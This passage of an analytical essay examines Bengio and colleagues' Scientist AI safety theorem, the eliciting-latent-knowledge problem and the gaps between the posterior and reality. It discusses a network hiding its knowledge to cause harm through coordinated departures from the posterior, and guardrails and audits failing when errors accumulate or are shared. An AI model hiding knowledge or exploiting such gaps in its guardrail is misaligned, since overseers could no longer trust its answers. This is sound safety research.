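a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H if Q is deployed behind its guardrail) − logit Pₙ(H if the system withholds every answer)

where logit p is the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and negative results count as zero. A Predictor is dangerous if a(Q) is above a limit A that the designers choose.

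Training starts from a randomly chosen network. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their penalty, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start, and let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

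probability that the current Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The proof is that the dangerous share within any band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands cannot be higher. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability would be no more than one in a million.

Showing that C and R are small is the difficult part. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many wrong answers that fit together. In their example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical turns in each user's conversation. If each misjudgment had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does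 not assume independence. They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training signal favours harmful consequences, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident.

Neither number can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

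### Error in the posterior

The definition of a(Q) uses Pₙ twice but never uses the true distribution of events, which Bengio and colleagues write as P\*. A Predictor therefore counts as safe if its added risk is within the limit when calculated from the posterior. Suppose the posterior probability of a serious data breach is 0.10% if the system withholds every answer and 0.12% if it is deployed. The added risk is about 0.18, below a limit of, say, 0.5. If the true chance with deployment is 10%, the true added risk is about 4.7, but this Predictor is still not classified as dangerous under the theorem.

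Bengio and colleagues state that safety is relative to Pₙ, and that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information for Pₙ to recognize the relevant hazards. In an appendix, they give a simpler argument for the limit of unlimited computation, where the Predictor approaches Pₙ. Its risk then approaches a(Pₙ), and the system is safe if a(Pₙ) ≤ A. They treat this inequality as a separate premise, which someone has to check or assume for each harmful event and each way of using the system.

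The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it does not guarantee the inequality. Suppose it allows any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the log odds of harm. If the effects add up, 1,000 such answers could add almost 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, and leave the details to future work.

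Even this premise is about risk as the posterior estimates it. A posterior that is certain that leaks are harmless will easily satisfy a(Pₙ) ≤ A when the only danger comes from leaks. Three gaps therefore separate the Predictor's answers from real safety:

| Gap | Example | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor differs from the posterior | The posterior puts the risk of a leak at 30%, and the Predictor answers 1% | The theorem, if C × R is small |
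| The posterior's own guarded answers add too much risk | Many answers are acceptable one by one but not together | The premise a(Pₙ) ≤ A |
| The posterior differs from the world | The posterior puts the risk of a leak at 0.1%, but every leak does harm | The conditions on the prior and the data |

A consistent error in the data can also defeat the reasoning behind the theorem. Suppose the people who judged the training conversations did not regard gradual influence as harmful, and nothing else in the data contradicts them. A single false belief in the posterior then produces all 10,000 coordinated misjudgments, which would be extraordinarily unlikely if each had to arise by chance. Training would lead towards this pattern because it is part of the target, Pₙ, and would penalize a Predictor that correctly warned about gradual influence.

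In response to a related worry, Bengio and colleagues say that when the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, Pₙ will represent that uncertainty and the guardrail should take it into account. This is a good answer if the learner is uncertain whether its reviewers are reliable, but it does not help if the learner has come to assign high probability to something false.

### Facts or what people would say

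The probability that the posterior assigns to reviewers being wrong depends on what the hidden variables represent. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically give facts a central role in explaining what people say. They offer three reasons. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes those causes predicts their statements better. One fact can explain statements in many contexts; for example, a property of a chemical compound can explain statements in papers, patents and safety notices. Facts also constrain one another in a way that statements don't, because people are free to contradict each other.

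The assumption addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A system may have learned a fact but still give the answer a person would give, because that answer fits its training data at least as well. This is most likely to happen where people are consistently wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions did harm, 50 of them by leaking private data, and the reviewers call every leak harmless. The learner considers three theories about the hidden variable "this action did harm":

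- It stands for real harm, and reviewers make random slips on 1% of actions.
- It stands for what reviewers would call harm, again with slips on 1% of actions.
- It stands for real harm, and reviewers overlook leaks but otherwise slip on 1% of actions.

The verdicts strongly favor the theory of what reviewers would say over the theory of real harm with random slips, much as in the earlier comparison of actual and recorded harm. After 50 leaks, the odds against the random-slips theory reach about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. The theory that adds the blind spot is true, but it predicts the verdicts only as well as the theory of what reviewers would say. If describing the blind spot takes ten extra bits, the true theory starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it, and more verdicts will not improve those odds.

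Evidence from people who do not share the blind spot could help. Suppose some of those affected complain of stolen money, and each complaint is ten times as probable under the true theory as under its rival. After three complaints the two theories are about equally probable, and after a fourth the true theory is favored by about 10 to 1. The assumption is therefore plausible for facts that leave independent traces in many places, but much less so for harm that almost nobody notices.

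Even with complaints in the data, a learner might infer that data leaked and people lost money, yet still use "did harm" to mean whatever reviewers would call harm. When asked about harm, it could then leave out damage it had inferred. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden variable's meaning must fit its paraphrases, translations and logical consequences, as well as measurements, across many sources. A divergent meaning would need a longer description, which should rule out arbitrary meanings. This is less effective against "what people would say", which is also a simple meaning and survives translation if speakers of every language make the same mistake. Logical consequences and measurements are the better test, provided the people who supply them have not made that mistake too.

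Experiments on small networks give the assumption limited support. Krestnikov's networks generally did not favour the truth over a consistent false rule. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' networks learned which sources to trust only after training on correct answers. None of these networks had the hidden variables that the Scientist AI would use.

### Replies to the ELK objection

Bengio and colleagues say that their design reduces the ELK problem, though they do not claim to have solved it. The Explainer must express its hidden variables in ordinary language, and the Predictor must give those statements probabilities that affect the final answer. An explanation that merely sounds good should then clash with other probabilities and raise the penalty. They concede that the network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

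The paper adds that its safety guarantee does not need a full solution, because a network that hid its knowledge to cause harm would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way, and the theorem covers such departures. This reply fails if "harm" means what people call harm under the posterior itself. The paper also discusses a systematic shift in meaning, and argues that one leading to H would be rare among Predictors. But that argument treats the shift as a fault of the Predictor, so it assumes that the meaning under the posterior is correct.

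In his talk, Bengio relies on the difference between confident and unconfident answers. He says the system's confident answers can be trusted once it has enough data and computing power. At worst, he says, its answers leave out some of what it has learned, and it confirms only what humans would say can be deduced. If it is unsure whether an action will do harm, the cautious course is to avoid the action.

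This argument applies to statements that are certainly true or false given the data, but future harm is usually uncertain. Bengio therefore asks instead about the posterior, such as whether it puts the probability of harm between 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, which the system can find with enough computing power, but the answer is about Pₙ. For the learner that trusted its reviewers, "the posterior puts the harm rate below 8%" is true, though the actual rate is 10%. A false factual observation weakens the argument further, since the system can then be fully confident of a falsehood.

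Asked at the talk which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of hidden variables drift. He has arguments against it but said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those of an ordinary language model. This test could detect a variable with a bizarre meaning, but it would probably miss one that had drifted towards common opinion, because ordinary language models learn from the same human text.

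The 2026 paper proposes a wider range of tests, which check whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, whether they are logically consistent, and whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". These tests would show whether it handles the two forms of statement consistently. To test for a shared human error, researchers would also need cases where most sources are wrong and the right answer is known but absent from the training data.

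### Criticism and planned experiments

The critique *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that one cannot deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. Observation alone may show that two things go together without showing which causes the other. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that humans are usually right when they use causal language. Another response was that a system relying on this would only be indexing what people already know.

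The framework includes the rule about time. Bengio and colleagues also admit that some causal models will remain indistinguishable, but they give a harmless example, whether an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds or the reverse. The assumption that people are usually right about causes is more concerning here. It is reasonable on average, but it would carry any causal mistake that most people share into the posterior.

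Experiments are another possible remedy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out the earlier version of the proposal, describes how to use probabilistic predictions to design experiments. People could run these experiments and add the results to the data for a later Predictor. For the reviewers, this would mean using the Predictor to choose which actions to audit.

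However, a learner that is confident of a falsehood may choose its audits badly. If it assigns a 0.1% probability to a leak having done harm, the expected information from auditing that leak is at most about 0.011 bits. Auditing an action it considers 50% likely to have done harm could yield a full bit. An auditor who follows its advice will examine the actions it is uncertain about first and may never reach the leaks. Auditing some actions at random would avoid this, though detecting rare kinds of harm would require a large sample.

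The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero says some of the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. 80000_Hours reports that some critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. It also describes two lines of experiment that LawZero plans. One is to train small models from scratch on the Scientist AI objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to adapt existing open models, which would be quicker but lose the mathematical guarantees.

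Models trained from scratch would show more clearly how the method handles consistent errors, because researchers could control which errors the data contain. An adapted model would start with any mistakes it had learned from ordinary text. If it gave the common but wrong answer, researchers could not easily tell whether the new training had caused the mistake or failed to remove it.
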